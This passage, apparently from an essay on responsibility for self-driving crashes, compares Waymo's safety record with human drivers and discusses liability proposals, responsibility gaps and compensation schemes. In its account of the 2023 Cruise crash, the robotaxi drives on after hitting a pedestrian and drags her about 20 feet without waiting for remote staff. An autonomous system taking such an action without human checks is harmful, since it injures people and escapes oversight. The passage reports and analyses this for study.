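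Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes as much road as stopping from about 16 mph. A Waymo travelling at 15 mph would therefore probably have stopped just before reaching the girl if she had appeared at the same distance. Slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph takes as much road as stopping from about 10 mph, so the human driver in Waymo's model could have stopped in time from 10 mph, or slightly faster, because a slower car travels less far before its driver reacts. At 15 mph that driver would probably still have hit her, though less hard.

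The calculation uses rounded speeds and the margin at 15 mph is thin, but it suggests that both sides are partly right. The car seems to have done better than most attentive drivers would have from the same speed, but it might have missed the girl if it had kept to the school-zone limit for another few car lengths. Slowing early in Santa Monica would have meant anticipating a child the car could not see, whereas the Waymo in Dallas slowed for a visible man who might step into its lane. An average crash rate cannot show whether a driver owes a child that much caution, because that depends on the driver's duty in each encounter.

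The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its account in March 2026. NHTSA's investigation was apparently still open in November, when the agency opened another into Waymos that pass stopped school buses, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### Whether everyone shares in the benefit

The argument is strongest if the fleet lowers everyone's risk. Even a person who dies in a crash then had a better chance of surviving with the cars on the road than without them, and could have agreed beforehand to their introduction out of self-interest alone. The philosopher Johann Frick defends this kind of reasoning in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He argues it can be right to give all children the vaccine that offers each of them the best chance, even if it is certain to fail a few, because nobody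 knows in advance who they will be.

This defence fails if total harm falls but one group's risk rises, because members of that group could reasonably object to being put in more danger to make other people safer. Waymo's figures are strong evidence that this has not happened to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, whose injury crashes have all fallen by more than 80%. But Waymo does not give separate figures for children, people in wheelchairs or road workers, and a weakness in the software might affect any of these groups.

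Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 mile in every 1,000 is in some unusual setting where the cars are ten times as likely as human drivers to injure someone. Over 271.3 million miles, the cars would have about 10 injury crashes there, compared with 1 for human drivers. The overall reduction would still be 82%, compared with 83% if the cars had no crashes in that setting. The problem would not be noticeable from the average alone, but someone reading the individual crash reports might notice it.

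Less harm per mile does not always mean less harm in total. A robotaxi prevents injuries only if it replaces human driving. If it replaces a train journey, or drives empty between passengers, it adds a small risk. On Waymo's figures, the fleet reduces injury crashes overall as long as at least 18 of every 100 miles replace miles driven by average human drivers. Robotaxis probably clear that threshold easily today, because they mostly compete with taxis and private cars. But the city's reduction in injury crashes per robotaxi mile would be smaller than 82%.

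### Whether a lower total excuses a particular death

Someone can still be to blame for a given death even if the fleet makes everyone safer. Suppose that a fleet kills 20 people a year, where the human drivers it replaced would have killed 100, and that 5 of the 20 die because of a software fault that the company knows about and could fix in a week. Saving 80 lives is an excellent reason to have the fleet on the road, but not to leave the fault unfixed, because the repaired fleet would kill only 15.

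The aggregate argument compares the fleet with human drivers, but blame usually depends on what the company could reasonably have done instead. A surgeon with the best survival rate in the country is still at fault if she leaves a sponge inside a patient. Her record is a reason to let her keep operating, and it might make people more forgiving, but she could still have avoided the mistake.

The harm from delay does excuse the company in some cases. If the repair took a year and the company had to withdraw every car during it, 80 more people would die to save 5. The company would be right to keep the cars running while it worked on the repair, and a death during that year would be much closer to true residual risk. It would still have to do the work promptly and take any easy precautions, such as avoiding the streets where the fault occurs.

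People who care only about results can cite the Chamber of Commerce's concern in the Key Largo appeal that liability discourages companies from offering systems that save lives. This is a good reason not to blame companies for deaths they could not have prevented, but a much weaker one when the fault was cheap to fix.

Waymo says that its crash comparison with human drivers shows a benefit but does not establish that its cars are "safe enough". It judges that before releasing new software, using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Teoh and colleagues similarly write that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a fleet safe.

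The argument would probably not have cleared Tesla of blame for the Mountain View crash, even if its figures had been sound. If Autopilot did prevent more deaths than it caused in 2018, Tesla could have kept all of that benefit and still given Huang the lost-lane alert that it added later.

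## The view that a good average does not excuse a particular failure

A human driver cannot use past good driving to excuse a present mistake. Someone who has driven for 40 years without an accident and then causes a crash by running a red light while drunk is as guilty as someone with a worse record, although a judge might consider the record in sentencing. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated cars, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, want the same rule for computer drivers. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they write that a person who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and they would apply the same principle to a fleet that halves deaths.

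People who hold this view think a fleet has to be at least as safe as human drivers overall to be acceptable. But they argue that it also owes a duty of care to each person it meets, and that it breaches this duty if it does something that would be negligent in a human driver. On this view, the people it has saved elsewhere cannot waive the duty for the person in front of it.

### The reasonable-driver proposal

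Koopman and Widen imagine a man asleep in an automated car whose maker has told him he can take a nap. The car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk. If he had been driving, breaking the traffic law would normally be enough to establish negligence. But he was only doing what the maker had said he could, and it is unclear under American law who, if anyone, was negligent in his place.

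*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes that legislatures fill this gap by creating a legal category called the "computer driver". An injured person could then sue the manufacturer for the computer's negligent driving, much as she would sue a human driver. The manufacturer would be responsible because it is the party that can make the driving safer. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) proposes holding the computer to the standard of a reasonable driver rather than an average one. A reasonable driver is sober and attentive, and takes as much care as the situation requires.

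The proposal would make ordinary lawsuits simpler. A design-defect claim like the one over the Key Largo crash needs experts to argue about which cameras, maps and brakes the maker could have fitted. A jury would instead mainly have to decide whether a careful person would have stopped, as juries already do when one human driver hits another. Product liability would keep its more usual role. The manufacturer would keep the usual defences, so a jury could reduce a pedestrian's damages by her share of the fault if she had crossed against the signal.

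The rules become more complicated when a human supervises the computer. Widen and Koopman's *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* distinguishes four modes of operation (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and sets out when responsibility passes from the computer to the human. A supervising driver has to step in when he could reasonably be expected to know that he should, but the car also has to monitor him effectively. Under such rules, Walter Huang's inattention in the Mountain View crash would presumably have counted against him but would not have excused Tesla's weak checks on whether he was watching.

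American legislatures had not adopted a "reasonable computer driver" standard by May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, though Britain has written a similar benchmark into law. Bills in Missouri would make companies liable for negligence in how an automated car operates as well as for product defects. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, told state senators in *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that changing the liability rules was premature.

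### What an average leaves out

In a deliberately extreme thought experiment, Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* imagines that automated cars replace every human driver in the United States and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children in school-zone crosswalks, hit by cars that were speeding and had just run a red light. Few people would call this an unqualified success.

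The example shows that the total is not the only thing that matters, but not how much the other things matter. It is probably persuasive partly because people suspect that such a regular fault must be easy to fix. If nobody could fix it, and the only alternative was to let human drivers kill 40,000 people again, the choice would be much harder.

A good overall safety record can conceal lawbreaking. Tesla had to recall a driver-assistance system that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, think that even if a study found that rolling stops improve safety overall by preventing rear-end collisions, most people would still consider the risk unreasonable. They think the maker could also still be liable if a car rolled through a stop sign and hit a pedestrian it had not detected. They argue elsewhere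 that a company that thinks a traffic law is too strict should lobby to change it.

A falling total can also hide a transfer of risk. In another of their examples, total deaths halve while pedestrian deaths double. About 7,500 of the 40,000 people who die on American roads each year are pedestrians, so the new total of 20,000 would include 15,000 pedestrians, while deaths among everyone else would fall by about 85%. Waymo's figures show no such transfer, but this is visible only because the company reports pedestrians separately.

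Koopman and Widen also worry about recurring failures, which regulators already examine separately from a vehicle's average safety. NHTSA investigated Tesla's Autopilot over repeated collisions with emergency vehicles (at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death) to find out whether the pattern revealed a defect. Koopman and Widen note that the agency has not historically considered whether a vehicle reduces harm overall.

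Finally, a good average may have nothing to do with how well the computer drives. Koopman and Widen cite an estimate by Noah Goodall that early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off. The same cars still had far fewer crashes than the national fleet, which mostly lacked features such as automatic emergency braking. Such features can make a car seem safe even when its computer drives poorly, an effect Koopman and Widen call a "risk subsidy".

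Koopman therefore wants a minimum standard for each of these concerns, and doing well on one could not make up for failing another. He compares them to air and water, since extra air doesn't help someone who has no water. He doesn't demand perfection, and once a fleet meets every minimum he sees no reason to hold it back. But comparing the minimums to air and water makes them sound firmer than they can be. If analysts divide road users into enough groups, some group's crash rate will go up by chance, and a fleet that saves thousands of people should not be taken off the road for that. Koopman allows for this to some extent by objecting only to a "substantive" increase, but someone still has to decide how large an increase is substantive.

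### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside was waiting at a red light in San Francisco, next to a Nissan with a human driver in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a pedestrian started across the far side of the intersection against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

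Cruise later commissioned reports from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. In Koopman (2024), *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the two are combined into a single timeline:

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | – |
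| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | It stops on top of her | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again | Up to 7.7 |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. The pedestrian suffered severe injuries but survived.

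### The first impact

Once she was in its lane, the robotaxi would have had to start braking within about a fifth of a second to avoid hitting her, because stopping from 18.4 mph takes about 16 feet of firm braking. A human could not have reacted that fast, but Exponent found that the car could have avoided her entirely if it had braked at once.

The Cruise robotaxi had a camera image of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian more than two seconds before she entered the robotaxi's lane. A rough calculation suggests that a driver who noticed that collision and took a second and a half to react would have stopped about 20 feet short of her. The software was tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian, and its predictions of their paths were consistent with a collision, but it was not designed to consider whether two other road users might hit each other. Cruise's staff later said it was "unrealistic"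 to expect the software to have tracked her through the collision. Exponent accepted that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

The self-driving car had also sped up, from 5.5 to 13.5 mph, during the 2.6 seconds that she was crossing its lane. It had predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way in time. The Nissan's driver also sped up. Koopman thinks the self-driving car's acceleration may have broken a California law that requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The law also allows "any other action" needed to keep the pedestrian safe, so a breach is arguable but not certain.

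The reasonable-driver standard does not settle whether the robotaxi was to blame for the first impact, because that depends on when the driver's duty to react began. If it began when the pedestrian entered the lane, the robotaxi did about as well as a human could, but if it began earlier, when she stopped in traffic or when the Nissan hit her, a careful driver would probably have done better. There are similar disputes over the Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica and a robotaxi run by Amazon's Zoox that hit a parked car's opening door on 17 January 2026. Zoox said that "contact was unavoidable". Koopman questions this kind of claim in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* Contact may have been unavoidable once the door moved, but careful drivers leave room for opening doors when they can.

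### The dragging

The robotaxi's next action is much easier to judge. It stopped with the pedestrian underneath it, and a twentieth of a second later it started moving again towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after some collisions to avoid blocking traffic. Engineers call such a stop a "minimal risk condition", but the term means only that the car has reached a stable stop, which may not be in the safest place or reached in the safest way. The software had lost track of the pedestrian just before the impact, partly because she was too close to the car for its lidar to detect her properly. It then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. A camera on the car's left had her legs in view throughout, but the software neither identified nor tracked them. An error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move.

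Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving. They could see that a pedestrian had landed on the hood. If the car had waited a few seconds for their advice, they could have told it to stay where it was. Exponent itself concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

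Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, lists five things the robotaxi should have done better: it approached the crosswalk too fast, did not react to the Nissan's collision, braked late, did not call the emergency services, and dragged the pedestrian. He thinks a human driver might have done about as badly on most of these, but not the dragging, which he expects people would find hardest to forgive.

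The Nissan's driver was to blame for hitting the woman and fleeing, and without that collision the Cruise robotaxi would have passed her safely. That explains how she came to be under the robotaxi, but nobody else made it pull over and drag her. In the Center for Auto Safety's interview *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, Widen said that a human driver who had dragged her would have been liable for making her injuries worse. In theory Cruise would be liable too, he said, because it had accepted that its cars owed other road users a duty of care. That liability would not cover the injuries the Nissan caused.

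Although she survived, the crash is relevant to rare deaths because the policy of pulling over was as bad as it would have been if she had died. The robotaxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. It stopped after 20 because her legs made a wheel slip, which the software registered as a problem with the car's motion. The software still had not detected a person underneath. Any Cruise car running the same software could have done the same thing after a similar collision, and such collisions were so rare that the fault could have gone unnoticed for a long time while the company's average looked good.

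### What Cruise disclosed and what it cost

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, used the average to defend keeping the rest of the fleet on the road. According to Koopman, he called the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case", and judged it in the context of the company's overall safety record. The collision probably was a rare edge case, but that was no reason to think the other cars would behave any better after the next collision.

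The company was also slow to tell people about the dragging. More than 100 employees, including Vogt, knew about it by the time Cruise met regulators and reporters on 3 October. City officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise, but reporters saw a version that ended at the moment of impact. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had not told it about the dragging at their meeting. Cruise said it had tried to show the DMV the full video but had a poor internet connection, and nobody from the company mentioned the dragging. NHTSA received the full video, but the written reports Cruise had to send the agency after one day and after ten days both omitted the dragging.

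On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented their safety. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision. Vogt resigned, other employees who had dealt with regulators left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

In 2024 California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500 and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million. The company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It reportedly settled with the pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

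All three fines were for what Cruise told regulators, not for how its car drove. Koopman thinks the poor disclosure, not the crash, was the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service. So Cruise's collapse is weak evidence that regulators or the public will judge a fleet by its worst crash. The settlement also meant that no court had to rule on whether the driving was negligent.

### Geistfeld's reply

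Mark Geistfeld, who teaches tort law at New York University, thinks courts can judge negligence by a fleet's overall performance. According to NYU Law's 2017 summary of his argument, the cars in a fleet share one operating system, so in effect a single driver is driving all of them by general rules. He concludes that when the system works as designed and a crash still happens, a court should ask whether the design was reasonably safe. The whole fleet's performance is the best evidence of that, and the details of one crash are much weaker evidence.

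Geistfeld concludes that a manufacturer has met its duty to design a reasonably safe system if testing before release shows that its cars are at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. The manufacturer must also warn buyers about the remaining risk, which it could do by publishing what the car costs to insure. It would still be liable for hardware failures, programming errors, and designs that treat bystanders worse than its customers. Liability for such designs addresses much of Koopman and Widen's worry about moving risk onto pedestrians.

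There are good reasons to judge a car's driving policy instead of a single drive. The argument that Autopilot's steering was equally at fault on every morning it swerved already does this. Courts that judge one crash at a time see only the encounters that ended badly, and hindsight makes those look easier to avoid than they were. Koopman expects the public to judge one crash at a time too. He thinks most people will compare the car to their own driving, which they consider above average, and give it almost no credit for the crashes it prevents. He is mainly predicting how people will react, and he could be right even if the reaction is unfair. He allows that people may become more forgiving if fleets prove 10 or 100 times safer than humans.

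A fleet's average is a coarse measure of its driving policy. A policy contains thousands of smaller rules, and one of Cruise's was to pull over after certain collisions without waiting for a human to check. That rule can be unreasonable even if the rest of the system is excellent. People often discover such a rule by looking closely at one crash, so judging each encounter and judging the policy are less opposed than they seem. The crash provides evidence of a fault in the rule that the car followed.

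Geistfeld's test also relies on evidence from before the release, so it does not obviously cover what a company learns later. The test would also be hard to pass for deaths. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal crash or death per 74 million miles, but Koopman and Widen put each robotaxi company's experience in 2023 at roughly one to three million miles, so Cruise could not have shown that its cars would halve deaths.

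It is also unclear whether the dragging would fall under Geistfeld's exception for programming errors. Exponent found no failure of hardware or software. The system worked as designed, but its designers had not built it to recognise a person under the car. If a court calls this an error, the exception would cover many of the crashes that Koopman and Widen have in mind. If the court calls it the normal working of an imperfect design, a good average would excuse the dragging.

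### When a safer machine makes stranger mistakes

A computer can watch in every direction at once and never gets drunk, but it may fail to understand something that is obvious to a child, so its mistakes will differ from a human's. Judging each crash by what a careful human would have done counts the mistakes that only the computer makes but gives it no credit for the crashes that only a computer could have avoided, which could penalise the safer of two designs.

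Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, and that attentive driving would have saved 40 of them. One company builds a fleet that drives just as an attentive human would. Another builds a fleet that reacts much faster. The faster fleet saves 20 of the 60 people whom even an attentive human would have killed, but it also makes strange mistakes that kill 10 people whom any attentive human would not have killed.

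| | Deaths per year | Deaths an attentive human would have avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Present human drivers | 100 | 40 |
| Fleet that drives like an attentive human | 60 | 0 |
| Fleet that reacts faster but makes strange mistakes | 50 | 10 |

The fast fleet halves deaths, so its maker passes Geistfeld's test and generally owes nothing for any of the 50. The humanlike fleet's maker fails the test and has to defend its design in the ordinary way. Under the reasonable-driver standard, the humanlike fleet's maker owes nothing, while the fast fleet's maker has to pay for 10 deaths, or $100 million a year at $10 million each. If both fleets cost the same to build, that standard would give a company a financial reason to build the humanlike one, which kills 10 more people.

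The fast fleet's maker is still better off than the drivers it replaces, since they and their insurers would have had to answer for 40 deaths. The proposal therefore does not favour human driving over the fast fleet. Whether it favours the humanlike fleet over the fast one depends on whether the maker can correct the strange mistakes.

Suppose the manufacturer can repair the mistakes for $30 million a year without slowing the cars' reactions. Under the reasonable-driver standard, the repair saves it $70 million, and deaths fall to 40, fewer than with either original design. Under Geistfeld's test, it has no such incentive unless the mistakes count as programming errors, though a recall or bad publicity might provide one. But if the mistakes come from the design that makes the cars react quickly, and no repair is possible, the reasonable-driver standard is the more dangerous rule.

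Cruise's mistake looks correctable. Keeping a car still after it hits something that might be a person does not delay its braking before the collision. The car would have blocked a lane for longer, and Cruise's cars had already drawn criticism for blocking traffic, but that is a minor problem compared with dragging someone. Some errors of perception may be harder to fix in isolation, because retraining a system to recognise one kind of object can make it worse at recognising another.

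A court could also give the fleet's record some weight without letting it decide the case. Marchant (2025) proposes a similar compromise, in which following private safety standards would partly shield a company from liability. If a good record worked the same way, the fast fleet's maker might owe the 10 families compensation but not punitive damages. Koopman and Widen could probably accept this, since they agree that a human driver's history can affect the penalty. This compromise would not remove the incentive to build the humanlike fleet, because the $100 million in the example is all compensation.

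## The view that nobody may be blameworthy but victims must be compensated

An automated car could kill someone through a mistake that its makers had no reasonable chance of finding, while its owner and passengers did nothing wrong. A court that could award damages only against someone blameworthy could then award the victim's family nothing. People who think this is unjust want to compensate victims without deciding who was to blame, and some doubt that anyone would be to blame in such a case.

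### The responsibility gap

The problem got its name from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). On his account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do. If an ordinary machine behaves as its operating manual describes, the operator can predict what it will do, and she accepts responsibility by switching it on. If it behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible.

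A machine that learns may do things that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. In one of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child. Its maker never programmed it to gallop, and the child's parents had no reason to expect that it would.

Matthias describes programmers gradually losing control of their machines. Someone who writes every line of a program can find a mistake and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so engineers have to test it to find out what it will do. A system that keeps learning in use can change after the tests, and it must make some mistakes to learn. Matthias thinks that society cannot do without such machines, but that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for machine actions they could not sufficiently control.

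A learned driving policy partly fits this description. An engineer may be unable to explain why a network mistook one line for another, the owner has never seen the training data, and the passenger may be asleep. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) gives self-driving errors that developers could not reasonably predict as an example of a possible gap. But manufacturers generally train the software before release, and each car runs a fixed version until the next update. Unlike the maker of the robot dog, a car company can test the version its customers will use, replay an error and withdraw the software.

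Matthias also argues that statistical knowledge does not help to settle responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. This seems too hasty for a fleet of cars, because a company that can estimate how many people its policy will kill knows enough to decide whether to release it, even if it cannot tell where they will die. The responsibility gap for cars is therefore probably limited to kinds of error that reasonable testing would not have revealed.

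### Replies to the gap

Accidents for which nobody is to blame happened long before machines could learn. A driver who has a first, unforeseeable heart attack at the wheel may kill someone without being at fault. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that the debate about responsibility gaps in technology corresponds to old disputes about responsibility in general. These gaps still matter because automation could increase the number of deaths for which nobody is to blame.

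*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that losing control is not enough to excuse someone. It gives the example of a man with epilepsy who decides to drive, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he knew the risk when he set off. The chapter applies the same reasoning to the occupant of a self-driving car, who knows that it might hit a cyclist.

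The comparison is weak for the occupant, because the man with epilepsy makes the road more dangerous than it would be if someone else drove him, whereas a passenger in a car that is safer than a human driver makes the road safer. The comparison works better against a company that releases software knowing roughly what kinds of mistake it makes. The chapter also accepts that there may be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

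Others think that too many people are responsible, not too few, which Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* calls "responsibility abundance". The handbook chapter shows how hard it can be to divide blame, using the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody had failed to check them, and the ship was poorly designed. Each person's share of the blame was hard to work out, but that did not mean nobody was to blame. Mountain View resembles the ferry more than the robot dog, because the Highway Patrol, Caltrans, Tesla and Walter Huang could each have done something differently.

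A company may also be at fault when none of its employees is. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that in a supposed responsibility gap, either many people share responsibility or a group is responsible as a group. Suppose that one team at a carmaker accepts occasional steering errors because another team has promised that drivers will be watching. The second team accepts a crude check on whether drivers are watching because it has heard that steering errors are rare. Each team has reasonably relied on the other, and it is nobody's job to consider the two decisions together. The company could have given someone that job, so it is fair to blame the company.

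Huang's family blamed Tesla for his death. According to Fortune, they alleged in their complaint that Tesla should have known the Model X was likely to leave its lane and hit fixed objects when used in foreseeable ways.

### Sharing the cost among users

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, ask who should be responsible for crashes once automated cars are safer than the average driver. They are reluctant to put the main burden on manufacturers, because heavy liability might stop manufacturers from developing cars that save lives. They would let the state require users to watch the road and intervene, but only while users have a real chance of preventing a crash.

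Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that this will last. German drivers had an accident causing injury about once every 1.46 million kilometres. If an automated car has one every 2 million kilometres, a user who travels 15,000 kilometres a year would face an accident she is supposed to prevent about once every 133 years, on average. They think publicly blaming her for a death she never had a real chance to prevent would be a kind of defamation, and worse if the state did it.

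People who hold this view think the user of a self-driving car should pay something after a fatal crash even if she is not to blame. Everyone who uses such a car exposes other people to a small risk, and luck determines whose car crashes. All users should therefore share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, which might depend on how far they travel. Suppose a million users each travel 10,000 miles a year, their cars kill 20 people a year, and compensation is $10 million for each death. Each user would pay $200 a year, or 2 cents a mile, whether or not her own car killed anyone.

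The alternative is to hold the unlucky user personally responsible for the death. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject this as part of a wider argument against moral luck. Nagel thought a bad outcome greatly increases a careless driver's blame but adds nothing to a faultless driver's. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that nobody who uses a car is entirely faultless, since even a careful driver knowingly puts others at some risk. If the slightest fault were enough for luck to matter, a careful driver who hit a child would deserve severe blame, which even Nagel would not accept.

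Nagel's defenders could avoid this result by saying that luck magnifies blame only in proportion to the original fault. But a passenger's fault in using a safe car is so slight that she would deserve very little blame, so the case for sharing the cost still holds.

It is less clear that Huang belongs in such a pool, because he had a duty to intervene, had twice done so, and knew that the car went wrong at one place on his route. The scheme might not protect Tesla either, since Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would keep a manufacturer liable if it knew about a major defect and thought the repair too expensive. Their example is the Ford Pinto, a 1970s American car notorious for catching fire when hit from behind.

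### What Huang's family could have claimed

Four kinds of scheme would pay a family without proof that anyone built the car carelessly. To compare them, suppose Huang's death caused a $10 million loss and a court assigned 50% of the fault to him, 30% to Tesla and 20% to the state. These figures are invented because no court ever divided the fault.

| Scheme | What the family must prove about the car | Who pays | Effect of Huang's distraction |
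|---|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability in California | A defect helped cause his death | Tesla $3 million, the state $2 million | Halves the payment |
| Manufacturer pays for every crash | He died in a crash of the company's car | Tesla $10 million | None |
| Britain's insurer-pays rule, if the car had been self-driving | The car at least partly caused the crash | His insurer $10 million, which it may then try to recover | None, if he was allowed to look away |
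| The EU's new directive | A defect helped cause his death, though a court may presume this | Tesla $5 million | Halves the payment |

### Strict product liability

The family's *Complaint for Damages* (2019) accused Tesla of negligence and also made a claim under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. But the family still has to prove a defect. For a design, this usually means arguing about what the manufacturer could have done instead, much as in a negligence case.

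The family alleged that the car lacked a "properly designed crash avoidance system" and that other cars already had automatic emergency braking, KQED reported. The claim would have been hard to win, because the Tesla also had automatic emergency braking, and most other manufacturers had not designed theirs to recognise barriers either. Tesla won a similar case at trial in Southern California in 2023, over a 2019 crash involving Autopilot, according to Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024).

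California reduces damages for the victim's own fault even under strict liability. Its Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), another case about a fatal car crash. The division in the table is also slightly too simple, because a family can collect all of the recoverable lost earnings from either defendant.

The claim against the state, for a dangerous condition of public property, was not a strict-liability claim. The family had to show either that a public employee's negligence created the danger or that the state knew, or should have known, about it early enough to deal with it. Caltrans workers had found the wrecked cushion three days before Huang died, so the claim would depend largely on how quickly they could reasonably have made the place safe. Tesla's settlement did not end this claim. Minutes of the Superior Court of California, County of Santa Clara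 (2024) list lawyers for the family and for Caltrans at a hearing on 24 April, more than two weeks after the settlement.

### Manufacturer responsibility without a defect

In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin propose that manufacturers of highly automated cars finance compensation for injuries that arise from the cars' operation, in place of ordinary lawsuits. This would remove the argument over whether a car was defective. Under workers' compensation, employers similarly pay for injuries at work without anyone having to decide who was at fault.

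Abraham and Rabin would keep the law's focus on drivers during the long period when most cars still have them. Their scheme would therefore not have covered Huang, who was driving a Level 2 car. The Cato Institute's 2019 article *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents* proposes making manufacturers responsible for accidents involving any car, whatever its level of automation. Under that rule, Tesla would have had to pay for Huang's death even if Autopilot had been switched off.

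Making the manufacturer pay for everything creates a problem in cases like the Mountain View crash, where Huang would probably have survived if the crash cushion had been working. Unless Tesla could recover some of the money from the state, it would pay for the state's mistakes as well as its own, and the state would have less reason to repair its cushions quickly.

### Britain's insurer-pays rule

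Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must first compensate anyone who is injured, including the person in the driver's seat. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever is legally responsible, such as the manufacturer or a highway authority. Companies that have the money to wait still argue over whether the car was defective, but a victim's family does not have to prove a defect to be paid.

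The insurer may pay less if the injured person helped cause the accident. It owes the person in charge of the car nothing if the accident happened wholly because he negligently let the car drive itself when he should not have. It can also limit or refuse payment to a policyholder who changes the software without permission or fails to install an update that he knows, or ought to know, is critical for safety.

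The Act would not have covered Huang's crash, because it applies only while nobody needs to monitor the car, and a driver always had to monitor Autopilot. Standard British motor insurance compensates the people a driver injures but not the driver himself, so his family would have needed a separate personal-accident policy or a successful claim against Tesla or the highway authority. If the same steering error had happened in a car that officially allowed him to play a game, they could have recovered the whole loss from his insurer. That is a large difference to base on the car's legal classification, but it has some logic, because a driver who is allowed to look away has not neglected a duty by doing so.

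### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024 to replace rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so it would not have covered Huang's car. The directive treats software as a product, whether it provides driver assistance or full self-driving. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use and whether it can keep learning.

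The claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company does not comply. This rule would have been useful in the Key Largo case, where the two sides fought for years over the car's data. The court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use, or when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption. A car steering itself towards a barrier looks like an obvious malfunction, but Tesla would presumably argue that it had warned drivers about faded lines.

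Huang's distraction could reduce or even eliminate the payment. The state's share of the fault would not reduce it, because a company owes the victim the same amount even if a third party was also at fault. Tesla would have to pay the state's 20% as well as its own 30%, then try to recover the 20% from the state.

In most countries, a company can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. The family of someone killed by an undiscoverable error could therefore get nothing, which brings the responsibility gap back into a law meant to compensate victims even when nobody is to blame. But the defence is narrow. It fails if anyone could have discovered the defect, even if the company did not know about it, and knowledge gained after the sale counts for as long as the company controls the product through updates.

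A company can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety, if the update is within its control. In a case like Huang's, where a poor connection kept an update from reaching the car, a European court would have to decide whether the company or the owner was responsible for the connection, and whether the car was defective without the update.

### Whether payment alone gets errors fixed

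One objection to paying without blame is that companies will treat deaths as a business expense. The usual reply is that a company that has to pay for every death an error causes will fix the error whenever the repair costs less than the payments, and no court has to work out what precautions were reasonable. The Cato Institute's article makes a similar case against negligence law, which requires courts and drivers to weigh costs and benefits they are not equipped to judge. It adds that medical insurers, disability insurers and taxpayers now bear much of the cost of crashes.

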